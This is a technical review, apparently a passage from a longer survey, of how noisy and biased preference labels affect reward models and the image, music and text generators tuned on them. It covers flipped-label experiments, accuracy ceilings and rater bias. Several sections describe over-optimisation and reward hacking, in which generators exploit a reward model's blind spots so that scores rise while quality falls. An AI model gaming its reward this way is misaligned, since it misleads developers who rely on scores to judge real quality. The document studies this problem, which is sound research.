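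Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how the effect of label errors depends on which pairs are mislabeled, using HH-RLHF, a set of 160,800 pairs of chatbot replies. Reversing 30% of labels at random produced a reward model that disagreed with the original one on 20% of test pairs. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps gave 23%, but reversing the 30% with the smallest gaps gave 40%, close to the 44% from entirely random labels. The loss function alone doesn't explain this, because a reversed label produces a larger correction on a clear pair than on a close one. The result held for two kinds of network but comes from only one data set, so it needs repeating. If it is general, it is a problem for preference data, because people disagree most on close pairs.

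Errors can also favor one side. Suppose raters who prefer the right-hand picture click the left one 20% of the time but never make the opposite mistake. If the software randomly assigns the pictures to sides, each picture gains votes when it is on the left and loses them when it is on the right, so the effect is the same as flipping 10% of labels at random. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, for any model that compares two items by the difference between their scores.

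Shuffling doesn't help when raters' bias depends on the content. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer a muted picture to a vivid one, but a quarter of that 60% pick the vivid one anyway. The muted picture's recorded share falls to 45%, so errors in 15% of the votes have reversed the result. Random flips could do that only if they affected more than half of the votes. Nishimori and colleagues include an example of this kind of bias, an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's, but their proof doesn't cover it because it assumes error rates below one half.

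A developer usually can't work out the error rate from the labels. A 68% vote for A could mean that 68% of raters prefer it and none mistakenly chose the option they liked less, that 72.5% prefer it and 10% made that mistake, or that 80% prefer it and 20% did. *CleanRM* (2026) notes that the error rates of individual items are generally impossible to recover from noisy labels alone, so its method requires a small set of clean labels.

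Estimates of labelling error can be unreliable when there are no clean labels to check them against. Pan and colleagues used software that flags suspicious labels to estimate error rates in five text data sets. The estimates ranged from 1.4% to 47.8%, with 39.0% for HH-RLHF. But they counted 321,600 items in HH-RLHF, exactly twice its number of training pairs, so they apparently treated each reply as a separate item labelled good or bad. A decent reply that lost to a better one would then look mislabelled.

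### The accuracy ceiling

When raters disagree, no reward model can predict more votes on a pair than the share m that went to the more popular picture. To extend that limit to a whole data set, it helps to use the winning margin, d = 2m − 1, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous vote:

best accuracy on the pair = m = (1 + d)/2

agreement rate on the pair = m² + (1 − m)² = (1 + d²)/2

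Over a whole data set, an agreement rate of a means that the average of d² is 2a − 1. The accuracy ceiling depends on the average of d, which the agreement rate doesn't determine. It does set limits, however. Since d is never above 1, it is never smaller than d², so its average is at least 2a − 1. The average of d also can't exceed the square root of the average of d². Therefore

a ≤ accuracy ceiling ≤ ½(1 + √(2a − 1))

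ImageReward's annotators agreed on 65.3% of pairs, which puts the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy at predicting their individual votes between 65.3% and 77.7%. The ceiling would be 65.3% if annotators were unanimous on about 31% of pairs and split evenly on the rest, and 77.7% if every pair split 78 to 22. Real data lie somewhere between, so a reward model that predicts these annotators as well as they predict one another may still have up to 12 points to gain. It may do better than a person because each person's vote reflects their own slips and quirks, while a model can learn to pick the popular choice every time.

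The derivation assumes that raters are interchangeable and that each test label comes from one rater. The limit is higher when each label is a majority vote, because a panel is more likely than a single rater to pick the picture that most raters prefer.

With several votes per pair, researchers can estimate the ceiling more directly. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) estimates it from the share of votes for each answer, but warns that the estimate is biased when there are few votes. The bias can be large. If five people vote by tossing coins, the winning side gets 69% of the votes on average, although nobody could expect to predict more than half of them.

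This affects the ceilings in *TASTE*, a study of graphic design by Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026). Two panels of five professional designers compared posters, logos and similar work from four image generators on nine criteria. *TASTE* reports two ceilings, 74.1% and 76.7%. A small model trained on the designers' choices reached 61.1%.

The 74.1% is meant to show how often one designer matches the majority of the other four. But it is the winning side's average share of all five votes, so each designer's own vote helps decide the majority. The panels were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split 4–1 on 36.1% and split 3–2 on 46.6%. Any two designers on a panel therefore agreed 57.6% of the time on average, which puts the highest possible accuracy at predicting one designer's vote between 57.6% and 69.5%. Comparing each designer with the other four, and counting a tie among those four as half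 a match, gives about 60%. The trained model may therefore be much closer to human performance than the 13-point gap suggests, though this depends on whether its test labels were single votes or majorities.

Zhu and colleagues also asked whether the designers shared one order of preference or belonged to camps with different tastes. A reward model gives each output one score, which can represent a shared order with random errors but not two opposed orders. The researchers looked for cycles, in which the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Cycles appeared for 6% to 15% of prompts, compared with 21% expected from random rankings, and the researchers conclude that there were no camps. But a low rate of cycles doesn't rule out camps. If three designers shared one ranking and two shared its reverse, the majority would always follow the first group and no cycles would appear.

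A reliable estimate of the best possible score can expose mistakes in evaluation. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) points out that a model scoring close to that limit, or above it, may have trained on the test data.

### PickScore and the human experts

The best-known comparison between a reward model and people is in *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), by Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues. They trained PickScore on more than 580,000 choices by people who had typed their own prompts into a web application. On 500 test examples, each with a different prompt, PickScore scored 70.5% and human experts 68.0%. *Pick-a-Pic* calls this superhuman performance.

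The ceiling makes such a result less surprising. If every pair splits 78 to 22, a model that always picks the more popular image matches a rater's choice 78% of the time, while another person from the same population matches it 65% of the time. The model could score higher than individual raters just by making fewer errors of its own, even if its judgment is no better than theirs.

The experts also differed from the users whose choices they were trying to predict. They were friends and colleagues of the researchers and saw only the prompt and the two pictures, while the user who wrote the prompt knew what picture they had in mind. Kirstain and colleagues acknowledge this and say that PickScore beats only an annotator who doesn't know the user's intentions. PickScore had no information about those intentions either, but it had learned from thousands of users what such people tend to choose.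 The 68.0% is therefore not an agreement rate between similar raters and shouldn't be used in the ceiling formula.

Ties complicate the scores further. A prediction earned one point if it matched the user's answer and half a point if only one of them was a tie. Always predicting a tie would therefore score above 50%, because it would earn half a point on every pair where the user picked a winner and a full point on every real tie. A random predictor scored 56.8%, which is what constant ties would earn if users had called a tie on about 14% of examples. The researchers also used a separate validation set to tune how readily PickScore predicted a tie, while the experts had to use their own judgement.

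The 2.5-point lead on 500 examples is only about 12 correct answers, and the sampling error on each score is around two points. The paper gives a much narrower spread for PickScore, but that spread reflects only variation between training runs scored on the same examples. The result is good evidence that the model predicts users' preferences about as well as an outsider does, but weak evidence that it predicts them better.

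*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) offers a stricter test for tasks where a correct answer exists but nobody has recorded it. If many annotators agree with each other at a rate of a, and one being right doesn't make another less likely to be right, then the average annotator is right at most √a of the time. For an agreement rate of 65.3%, that limit is 81%, so a model would have to be right more than 81% of the time before anyone could safely call it superhuman. The test can't settle questions of taste, such as which of two pictures someone likes more, because they have no correct answer separate from the preference itself.

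### HPSv3 on four test sets

Later reward models have higher scores, but the scores vary widely between test sets. Ma and colleagues tested HPSv3, their 2025 reward model, on four of them:

| Test set | HPSv3's accuracy | Human comparison | Ceiling on single raters' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 66.8% | Two annotators agreed on 65.3% of pairs | 65.3–77.7% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 72.8% | Outside experts scored 68.0% | Unknown |
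| HPDv2 | 85.4% | Two labellers agreed on 78.1% of pairs | 78.1–87.5% |
| HPDv3 | 76.9% | Pairs selected for at least 90% agreement | About 90% or more |

HPSv3's accuracy is 19 points higher on HPDv2 than on ImageReward's pairs because HPDv2 includes many easy pairs from generators of very unequal quality. On both sets, its accuracy is slightly higher than the rate at which two people agree, so the gap doesn't mean that HPSv3 is usefully better at judging HPDv2's pictures. HPSv3 may also already be close to the limit on HPDv2, where Wu and colleagues found that a single labeller matched the group's average ranking on 85.0% of pairs.

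The Pick-a-Pic result is harder to interpret. The scores listed for five older models are identical to those in the original paper, which gave half points for ties. HPSv3 leads PickScore by 2.3 points, but if its score leaves ties out, the two scores are different measures.

Keeping only the test pairs that raters agree on raises a predictor's measured accuracy even when the predictor stays the same. If raters split 95 to 5 on half the pairs in a test and 60 to 40 on the other half, a predictor that always picks the more popular picture matches 77.5% of single votes. If the developer instead collects three votes on each pair and keeps only the unanimous pairs, most of the clear pairs remain but only 28% of the close ones do, and the remaining labels are more likely to match the popular choice. The same predictor then scores 94%.

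HPDv3's pairs were strictly selected, yet HPSv3 reaches only 76.9% accuracy on them. If the 90% agreement threshold applies to the test pairs, rater disagreement can explain at most about 10 points of the shortfall from 100%, and the rest comes from the model. HPSv3 therefore probably has more room to improve on HPDv3 than on HPDv2.

### Reversing labels on purpose

Researchers have tested the effect of randomly flipping preference labels, mostly with text. Shen, Sharma and Qin (*Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, 2024) trained four kinds of reward model, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, on four sets of chatbot replies. They reversed a growing share of the labels and report that performance was unaffected until 30% to 40% of them were wrong.

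With 30% of labels reversed, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy, so "unaffected" is too strong for some of the results. The lowest figure was for a 7-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF. If that model's best accuracy was 70%, the reversed labels would have lowered it to about 55%, only slightly better than guessing. Most of the other combinations of model and dataset lost less than 10% of their best accuracy.

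As the share of flipped labels grew, the models' confidence fell well before their accuracy did, and the predicted chance that the better reply would win moved towards 50%. Accuracy depends only on whether the better reply scores higher. By the flip formula, random flips shrink the score gap from the start but don't change which reply scores higher while the flip rate is below 50%. With 30% flips, an 80% preference becomes 62%, so a model that fits the labels perfectly still picks the better reply but is much less sure of it. Accuracy drops only when the gap is small enough for the model's estimation errors to reverse it, which takes a higher share of flips in larger data sets.

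A reward model damaged by flipped labels can look better on calibration error, a common check that measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from its actual success rate. On the UltraFeedback data, Shen and colleagues saw calibration error fall from 0.183 with no labels flipped to 0.086 with 30% flipped. The model trained on the original labels was overconfident, and the flips happened to correct this. A useless model that gave every pair a 50% chance could have a calibration error of zero.

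Wu found the same separation two years later. With 10% of labels reversed, a small reward model lost 0.9 points of accuracy, which a developer could easily overlook. Its average score gap halved when 16% of labels were reversed, compared with 33% for a larger model. According to the formula, the gap should halve at 25% for near-ties and sooner for clear pairs. Only the small model's result fits this, perhaps because each estimate comes from a curve fitted to just five reversal rates. As the labels carried less information about quality, the small model also relied more on a superficial feature, the length of the reply. The correlation between length and its scores rose from 0.16 to 0.29 with 30% of labels reversed.

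Other text experiments show a gradual decline instead of a threshold. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports 84.3% accuracy on the RewardBench test without added noise, 80.4% with a quarter of the labels randomised and 75.7% with half randomised. Because a random label is right half the time, these rates are equivalent to flipping 12.5% and 25% of the labels. In *PaTaRM* (2025), an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model declined steadily with 10% and 20% flips and fell to chance at 50%. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), in which the chance of a flip depends on the pair, found sharp falls in accuracy for all the existing methods tested.

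No one appears to have published the same experiment for a full-scale image, video or audio reward model. In the nearest equivalent, Nishimori and colleagues reversed 10% to 40% of preferences in a test on MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. Digits are far simpler than generated pictures, and the preferences in that test were artificial. Studies of image generators, including *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) and work by Wang and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, have reversed preferences while training the generator itself, so they don't isolate the effect on a reward model.

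The text results probably carry over only in part to images, video and audio, because added flips combine with errors already in the labels. If raters mislabel 20% of pairs and a researcher then flips 30% of the labels at random, 38% end up wrong, and the preferred output's margin above an even split shrinks to 24% of its true size. A data set with fewer initial errors can therefore tolerate more flips. With 30% of labels flipped, every model trained on UltraFeedback, which an AI labelled, kept at least 93% of its best accuracy, while models trained on HH-RLHF, which people labelled, kept between 79% and 93%. Initial errors can't be the whole explanation, since models trained on human votes from a public chatbot site kept almost as much accuracy as those trained on UltraFeedback. But raters disagree about close pairs of pictures or clips at least as much as about chatbot replies, so a developer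 shouldn't assume that another 30% of the labels for an image or audio reward model could be flipped without harm.

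## What noisy preferences do to the generator

Test accuracy measures how often a reward model is right on an ordinary mixture of pairs. Overrating the loser and underrating the winner lower it equally. But when a generator trains against the model, high-scoring outputs become more common, including bad ones that the model overrates, while good outputs that it underrates become rarer. If the model overrates outputs with a particular fault, that fault can therefore spread to most of what the generator makes, even if it was too rare in the test set to affect accuracy.

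### Choosing the best of n

Best-of-n sampling shows the effect without any training. The generator makes n pictures for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

Suppose people's liking for a generator's pictures is normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A noisy reward model adds a random error, also with standard deviation 1, to each picture's true value. It picks the better of two pictures 75% of the time. A second reward model scores 99% of pictures perfectly. The other 1% contain garbled lettering, and the model scores them at 5 when their true value is −3. This model picks the better of two pictures 98% of the time.

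| Pictures to choose from | Noisy model: score of the chosen picture | Noisy model: people's liking for it | Blind-spot model: score of the chosen picture | Blind-spot model: people's liking for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 64 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 3.6 | −0.2 |
| 256 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.8 | −2.6 |

With the noisy model, half of every gain in score is error and half is real, so people like the chosen picture more as n grows. The blind-spot model does better when there are only four pictures. But the chance that at least one picture contains garbled lettering is 15% with 16 pictures and 47% with 64, and the model always chooses a picture with garbled lettering if there is one. With 64 pictures, people would like a randomly picked one slightly more than the model's choice, even though the score is still rising. This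 is over-optimisation, and in this example it affects only the blind-spot model, which has the higher test accuracy.

Training can have the same result. The generator that maximizes the usual objective with a KL penalty multiplies each output's original probability by exp(r/β), apart from a normalizing constant, where r is the output's reward and β is the weight of the penalty. In the blind-spot model, garbled lettering would rise from 1% of pictures to 10% when β is 2, 48% when β is 1 and 97% when β is 0.5.

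Real reward models can also be accurate without being safe to optimise against. In *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric*, Alavi and Williamson (2026) found that a speech-quality predictor's agreement with human ratings doesn't indicate how much an optimiser can raise the predictor's score without improving the audio.

### When random label errors are enough

When the number of votes is limited, random flips let some kinds of output win comparisons they should have lost, and the reward model then overrates those outputs every time the generator makes them. The flips would be harmless only with unlimited votes, because they would then shrink score gaps without reversing them.

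Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this with a chatbot in *AlpacaFarm*. They collected comparisons of its answers to 10,000 instructions from three sources: people, a single GPT-4 prompt that chose very consistently, and a pool of 13 AI judges whose choices they reversed 25% of the time. They trained a reward model on each set of comparisons, optimised the chatbot against it with increasing strength, and checked how often judges preferred the resulting answers to those of an older model, Davinci003.

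With human labels and human judges, the win rate rose up to a point and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The same happened with the noisy pool of AI judges, but the win rate did not fall with the consistent GPT-4 prompt. Dubois and colleagues then used best-of-n sampling to find the cause. When they left out the reversals, the win rate kept rising with n, even though the 13 judges still disagreed with one another. Adding reversals to the single GPT-4 prompt seemed to be enough to make the win rate fall again. Of the reversal rates they tested (0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%), 25% was the lowest that caused over-optimisation.

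That threshold comes from one chatbot and 10,000 instructions. By the flip formula, a data set with 25% of its labels reversed is about as informative as a clean one a quarter its size, so the reward model learned about as much as it would have from 2,500 clean comparisons. The threshold should be higher for a larger data set.

People also judged chatbots trained on the different labels. Before this training, they preferred the chatbot's answers to Davinci003's 44% of the time. The rate was 43% after training on the noisy pool's labels, 50% with the GPT-4 prompt's and 55% with human labels. The gap between 43% and 50% fits the idea that noise wasted the training, although the two sets of labels also came from different judges. Human labels measured what the human judges wanted, and they gave the best result despite being much less consistent than GPT-4's. A single human vote differed from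 the majority of three others about 35% of the time, compared with 10% for GPT-4.

### MusicRL

The most striking success with noisy preferences came in music. Cideron and colleagues tuned MusicLM, Google's text-to-music generator, on 300,000 comparisons made by users of a public demo. They trained a reward model on 285,000 comparisons and tested it on the remaining 15,000, where it predicted the user's choice 60% of the time. To see how hard the task was, members of the team listened to 156 of the pairs and also chose the same clip as the user 60% of the time. With so few pairs, the true rate for the team could be about 52% to 68%. The team's 60% figure also measures agreement between the team and the users, and two users might agree more or less often.

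The tuned generator, MusicRL-U, was still a clear improvement on the original MusicLM. Cideron and colleagues hired raters with more than six years' experience of listening to varied styles of music. For each of 101 prompts, three raters heard a clip from each generator and scored both from 1 to 5, considering fit to the prompt, sound quality and overall appeal. When a rater gave the two clips different scores, MusicRL-U's scored higher 74% of the time.

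One explanation is that the errors in individual votes largely cancelled out over many votes. If two users also agree 60% of the time, the best possible model would predict between 60% and 72% of single votes, so the reward model, at 60%, may already be at its limit. Even if every pair splits about 72 to 28, which puts the limit at 72%, a model that predicts 60% of votes picks the more popular clip in about 72% of pairs.

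Cideron and colleagues didn't repeat the training with fewer votes, which would have tested this directly. Ban and colleagues ran the nearest equivalent for pictures. They trained reward models on different numbers of votes and used each to tune the image generator FLUX.2-dev. An AI judge preferred the tuned pictures to the originals 53.7% of the time when the reward model was trained on about 10,000 votes, 60.7% with about 100,000, 61.1% with about 500,000 and 64.2% with about 5.6 million. More votes helped, though with diminishing returns. Tuning also used automatic checks of whether pictures matched the prompt, so the votes don't account for the whole improvement. The researchers trained only once at each size.

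The 60% and the 74% also describe different comparisons, and the gap in quality was larger in the second. Users chose between two clips from the same generator, which were often about equally good. Raters compared clips from an old generator with clips from a new one that had been through thousands of small updates towards a higher score. Even guidance from a reward model with modest accuracy can add up to a large improvement. For example, suppose a reward model picks the better of two clips only 60% of the time, because of random error. If someone uses it to choose the best of 256 clips, the chosen clip will be better than a random one about 74% of the time. The exact match with MusicRL's result is a coincidence, since Cideron and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead.

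The reward model's scores fit this explanation, but they also overstated the improvement. During training, the average score rose from about −1.5 to more than 1.5. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a three-point lead corresponds to winning 95% of comparisons, whereas the raters' 74% win rate corresponds to a lead of only 1.05, about a third of the predicted improvement. This comparison is rough because the raters weren't the users whose votes trained the reward model, and the version they heard was from before the end of the run.

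Cideron and colleagues trained MusicRL-U for 5,000 steps but used the version from step 2,000, which they chose by looking at the scores and listening to the music. They report that over-optimisation set in after fewer than 2,000 steps on the user-preference reward, while their other rewards took around 10,000 steps to optimise. Optimising the user-preference reward too far could sharply lower an automatic measure of how well the music fitted its prompt. The 74% therefore applies to a version chosen before over-optimisation became severe. The paper doesn't report how raters would have judged the version from step 5,000.

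Another version, MusicRL-R, learned from automatic measures of sound quality and fit to the prompt, without any of the 300,000 votes. It beat MusicLM 83% of the time, and raters gave it the same average score as MusicRL-U, 3.54, compared with 3.07 for MusicLM. The sound-quality measure was based on human ratings of only 5,000 clips, with three raters each. On their own, the users' votes were therefore no more useful than a much smaller set of ratings on a narrower question.

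User preferences did help, however. When Cideron and colleagues trained MusicRL-R for another 1,000 steps on the user-preference reward, raters preferred the result to MusicRL-R 66% of the time. The extra training and selecting the model by ear may have contributed. But the users who voted were not the raters, and they had heard clips from a different version of MusicLM, which should have made it harder for any improvement to carry over.

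Averaging the votes and the larger gap between generators can explain how such noisy votes led to a clear improvement. Over-optimisation set in early, which shows that the reward model was reliable only near the original generator and that someone had to decide when to stop training.

### Reversing votes in image training

MusicRL doesn't show how much better the generator would have been with cleaner votes. Zhang and colleagues tested how noisier votes affect image generators. They used DPO to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL on a version of Pick-a-Pic with 959,000 comparisons, then repeated the training with 10%, 20% and 30% of the choices reversed at random. They graded the pictures with ImageReward and other learned scores.

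| Votes reversed | Stable Diffusion 1.5's ImageReward score | Share of the gain from DPO lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.16 | None |
| 10% | 0.05 | About 36% |
| 20% | 0.00 | 52% |
| 30% | −0.05 | About 68% |

Zhang and colleagues report the 52%, and the other shares follow from it. Their figures also imply that the untuned generator scored about −0.15, so training still helped a little even with 30% of votes reversed. The paper's description of this as a total deterioration is too strong.

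A weaker training signal would explain much of the loss. At the start of DPO, a reversed pair pushes the generator in the wrong direction as hard as a correct pair pushes it in the right one. The average push therefore shrinks by the same factor as in the flip formula, which is a reduction of 20%, 40% or 60% at the three flip rates. The measured losses are somewhat larger. The extra loss could come from added randomness in the updates, from later training, when the two pushes are no longer equal, or from ordinary variation between runs.

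SDXL held up better than the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.5 on some measures. With 10% of votes reversed, PickScore and aesthetic score fell for Stable Diffusion 1.5 but not for SDXL. SDXL's ImageReward score dropped from 0.87 to 0.79 with 10% reversed and to 0.70 with 20%. Stable Diffusion 1.5 lost about as many points but started from a much lower score.

No people graded these pictures, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone would notice the difference. PickScore is also an awkward measure here, because it was trained on Pick-a-Pic votes. The 0% row isn't a clean baseline, since the original votes already contained errors and minority tastes. Zhang and colleagues add that real minority votes depend on things like the difficulty of the pair, whereas theirs were spread evenly. Their remedy, Adaptive-DPO, gives less weight to pairs that look mislabelled.

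DPO can damage a generator even without reversed votes. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DPO without reversing any votes and found that its denoising error rose on both the preferred and the rejected pictures. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two errors, so it can fall while both rise, as long as the error on the rejected picture rises faster.

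The reason lies in how the two pictures share one set of weights. Let g_W and g_L be the gradients of the denoising error on the winner and the loser, and let η be the size of a training step. Each step tries to lower the winner's error and raise the loser's, which changes the winner's error by roughly

−η(‖g_W‖² − g_W · g_L)

This is positive, meaning the winner gets worse, when the two gradients point in similar directions and the loser's is large enough. Two pictures of the same red bicycle may well have similar gradients. A generator can therefore deteriorate during DPO even when the labels are good.

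### Reversing comparisons during reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues found a smaller loss when they added noise to Pref-GRPO, their version of group-based reinforcement learning. The generator, FLUX.1-dev, made eight pictures for each prompt. An already trained reward model compared every pair, and each picture's reward was the share of its seven comparisons that it won. With noise added, each comparison's outcome had a 10% chance of being reversed.

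| Measure | Untuned | Pref-GRPO | Pref-GRPO with 10% reversed | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniGenBench, fit to the prompt | 61.30 | 69.46 | 67.92 | 19% |
| T2I-CompBench, fit to the prompt | 48.17 | 51.85 | 51.03 | 22% |
| GenEval, fit to the prompt | 62.92 | 70.53 | 70.12 | 5% |
| UnifiedReward, a learned score | 3.04 | 3.26 | 3.22 | 18% |
| PickScore, a learned score | 22.42 | 23.02 | 22.90 | 20% |

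With the same share of preferences reversed, Stable Diffusion 1.5 lost about 36% of its ImageReward gain from DPO. The generators and measures differ, so the two results aren't directly comparable, and the set-ups also give good reason to expect a smaller loss here.

In Pref-GRPO, each picture's reward comes from comparisons with seven others, so an occasional reversal matters little. If 10% of comparisons are reversed, a picture that would have won all seven wins 6.3 on average, and one that would have lost all seven wins 0.7. If the eight pictures have a clear order from best to worst, the noisy rewards correlate with the clean ones at about 0.92. In the DPO experiment, each pair had only one vote, so no other vote on that pair could offset a reversal.

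*Pref-GRPO* also made its reversals afresh for each judgement, so if the generator later made a similar picture, the new judgement had its own 10% chance of being reversed. The reversals therefore didn't consistently favour any style or subject that training could reinforce. The reward model itself had been trained on votes without added reversals. Had Wang and colleagues reversed some of those votes before training the reward model, any resulting mistakes would have favoured the same kinds of picture throughout the run. *AlpacaFarm* did train its reward model on noisy votes, which is closer to what happens when real raters make errors. *Pref-GRPO* shows that its method tolerates random noise in the reward, which is easier than tolerating the errors of a reward model trained on noisy votes.

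### Whether people's liking follows the reward

The most direct way to see over-optimisation is to have people judge a series of versions from the same training run. Dubois and colleagues did this for text. Recent studies of images and audio mostly have people judge only the finished generator, if at all, and rely on AI judges or learned scores during training. For video, human judgements of successive versions seem to be missing.

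In *Z-Reward* (2026), people preferred the generator after training had raised its reward. The reward, which covered fit to the prompt, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility, rose steadily during training. In a blind comparison on the same prompts, people favoured the tuned generator over the version before reward training by a net 41.3%. The comparison doesn't show whether they would have liked a version from partway through training even more, or how much further training could have gone.

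When Ban and colleagues trained image generators on Arena votes alone, the reward kept rising after picture quality had levelled off and begun to fall, even though they had removed careless voters and still had about five million votes. They compared five versions of FLUX.2-dev, from steps 30 to 150 of training, with the original. According to their main AI judge, a version of Google's Gemini, even the best of the five won only 50.7% of the time. For another generator, Ideogram-4, the best version won 26.6% of the time against the original, so training on the votes had made it much worse.

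People never judged these preference-only versions. Arena's visitors voted only on generators that Ban and colleagues had trained with automatic checks as well as preferences. The first such version of FLUX.2-dev was rated 1190, up from 1133, which means it wins about 58% of votes against the original. Human votes on the preference-only versions would be useful because the AI judges disagreed about them. With Gemini as judge, FLUX.2-dev had a win rate of 50.7% after training on the Arena reward model and 46.1% after training on PickScore. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as judge, the PickScore version did better, 51.7% to 41.7%.

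Other studies suggest that the votes are only one source of the errors that training exploits. *DiT-Reward* (2026) compared two reward models trained on the same preference data but built on different kinds of network, and concluded that they can push a generator in different directions. The score from its own reward model rose from −0.94 to 5.06 during training. On the Bradley–Terry scale, that would mean the trained generator wins more than 99% of comparisons with its starting version, but only AI judges, not people, graded the pictures. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that each reward model it tested had its own bias.

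When Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on the HPSv2 reward model, the score kept rising while the pictures collapsed into oversaturated colour at around step 160. Training on UnifiedReward gradually made the pictures unnaturally dark. Much of the darkening disappeared when the researchers used UnifiedReward only to rank the pictures in each group, ignoring the size of the score gaps. Both UnifiedReward runs used the same reward model, trained on the same labels, so the way the scores were used in training must have been part of the problem.

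In speech, *RRPO* (2025) uses listener ratings as the final test of whether an emotional text-to-speech model has exploited its reward. Listeners rate both how well the voice expresses the requested emotion and how natural it sounds, because a model could improve one at the expense of the other. They hear only 50 sentences, ten for each of five emotions, so small changes would be hard to detect.

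Shin and colleagues' Korean voice is one of the few cases in which people judged successive stages of preference training. It beat the untuned voice after the second round of DPO, but not after the first or third. With so few labels, the changes between rounds may reflect small samples as much as over-optimisation. A developer who tested only the third round would have concluded that human preferences made the voice worse.

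## Errors that raters share and averaging cannot remove

Adding raters cancels errors only when the errors differ from one person to the next. If most raters lean the same way, a larger panel just measures the leaning more precisely. The average score from n raters has an expected squared error of

b² + s²/n

where b is the bias they share and s is the spread of their individual errors. If b is 0.5 and s is 1, the typical error is 1.12 with one rater, 0.60 with nine and 0.51 with a hundred. No panel can get it below 0.5.

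The same is true of votes. Suppose picture A is better than picture B by 0.5 units, and a rater's impression of the difference varies with a standard deviation of 1. B is glossier, and gloss adds 1.5 units to every rater's impression of it, so raters choose as if B were better by 1 unit.

| | No shared bias | Shared liking for gloss |
|---|---|---|
| One rater picks the better picture | 69% | 16% |
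| The majority of 3 picks it | 77% | 7% |
| The majority of 9 picks it | 89% | Under 1% |
| The majority of 25 picks it | 98% | Almost never |
| Two raters agree | 57% | 73% |

Raters' preference for glossy outputs makes most of the labels wrong but raises the agreement rate by 16 points, so a developer who looked only at agreement would choose the biased votes.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) has the same weakness, because it counts a bias that raters share as a real difference between items. Suppose the quality of a set of pictures has a variance of 0.5, a shared bias unrelated to quality adds another 0.5, and each rater's independent errors add 1. The single-rater ICC is 0.50, compared with 0.33 without the bias. Averaging nine raters' scores raises the reliability to 0.90, but the averages correlate with quality at only 0.67.

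Whether a shared preference is an error depends on what the developer wants to measure. If raters favor glossy pictures, their votes are useful for learning which pictures people find striking, but misleading as a measure of realism or fit to the prompt.

### Votes that say little about the prompt

The music votes that Cideron and colleagues collected are a clear example. MuLan, a model that estimates how well music fits a text, scored both clips in each pair of their evaluation set. Users chose the clip with the higher score only 51.6% of the time. With 15,000 pairs, the sampling error is about 0.4 percentage points, so the link between MuLan's scores and users' choices is probably real but very weak. An automatic measure of sound quality matched users' choices slightly more often, at 53.3%.

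The researchers also trained the reward model without the prompts, and its accuracy stayed at about 60%. Shortening the clips to between three and five seconds lowered accuracy to 56%. Users therefore seem to have responded to something that takes longer to hear than sound quality and has little to do with the prompt. The demonstration gave them no instructions, so they weren't breaking any rule.

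The 51.6% figure probably understates how much users cared about the prompt. MuLan's estimate isn't a human judgement, and MusicLM uses MuLan's representation of the prompt to generate the music. Both clips may therefore have scored about equally well, with differences too small to hear. Listeners' own ratings of the match might have been more strongly linked to the votes.

Tuning the generator on these votes slightly lowered its average MuLan score, which measures how well the music matches the prompt, from 0.58 to 0.55. Tuning it on the MuLan score itself raised the average to 0.71. Listeners still preferred the generator tuned on votes to the original, but another 300,000 votes of the same kind would probably not teach it to follow prompts.

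### Two questions with one answer

Raters may not give independent answers even when asked separate questions. For CMI-RewardBench, Ma and colleagues told annotators to judge musicality and fit to the prompt independently. They favoured the same clip on both in 3,309 of 4,027 cases (82.2%). This could be a halo effect, in which a general impression colours judgements of particular qualities. The qualities could also really go together, since a good generator is likely to be better at both.

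The agreement rates help to narrow this down. If a person's errors and tastes on the two questions were unrelated, their two votes could coincide at most

½(1 + √((2a − 1)(2c − 1)))

of the time, where a and c are the rates at which two people agree on each question. With the published 72.4% and 69.1%, this limit is about 71%. It is 75% with the higher agreement that the researchers found when they had the test set labelled again. The observed 82% exceeds both, so something personal must link each annotator's two answers. It could be an overall liking for one clip, or a fault in the singing that one person noticed and another missed.

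Averaging over many annotators would remove that personal link, but the remaining overlap could still be either a halo effect that all annotators share or a real correlation. A developer could test which it is by having different people answer each question, or by asking about musicality without showing the prompt.

Ma and colleagues have some evidence that the prompt affects judgements of musicality. Their reward model predicted 75.6% of musicality votes with the prompt and 70.2% without it. For prompts that combined text, lyrics and a reference recording, the gain was nearly 14 points. They suggest that an annotator who has read "lo-fi" may hear rough sound as a choice instead of a fault. They also point out that the prompt may simply help the model identify what the music was meant to be.

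On Music Arena, a public site where visitors cast one overall vote, a reward model's musicality score alone predicted the winner in 73.4% of pairs, and its prompt-match score alone did so in 69.7%. These figures are close because the two scores rise and fall together. Musicality had about six times the weight of prompt match in explaining the result, which overstates the difference between them.

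### Genre, openings and loudness

The same reward model tends to give classical, jazz and pop higher musicality scores than electronic or experimental music. The annotators may prefer those genres, or the generators may be better at them. The bias does little harm when both clips in a pair belong to the same genre, and the model predicted votes on low-scoring genres nearly as well as on the rest. It could do more harm in training, because a generator given a vague prompt can raise its score by switching to a higher-scoring genre.

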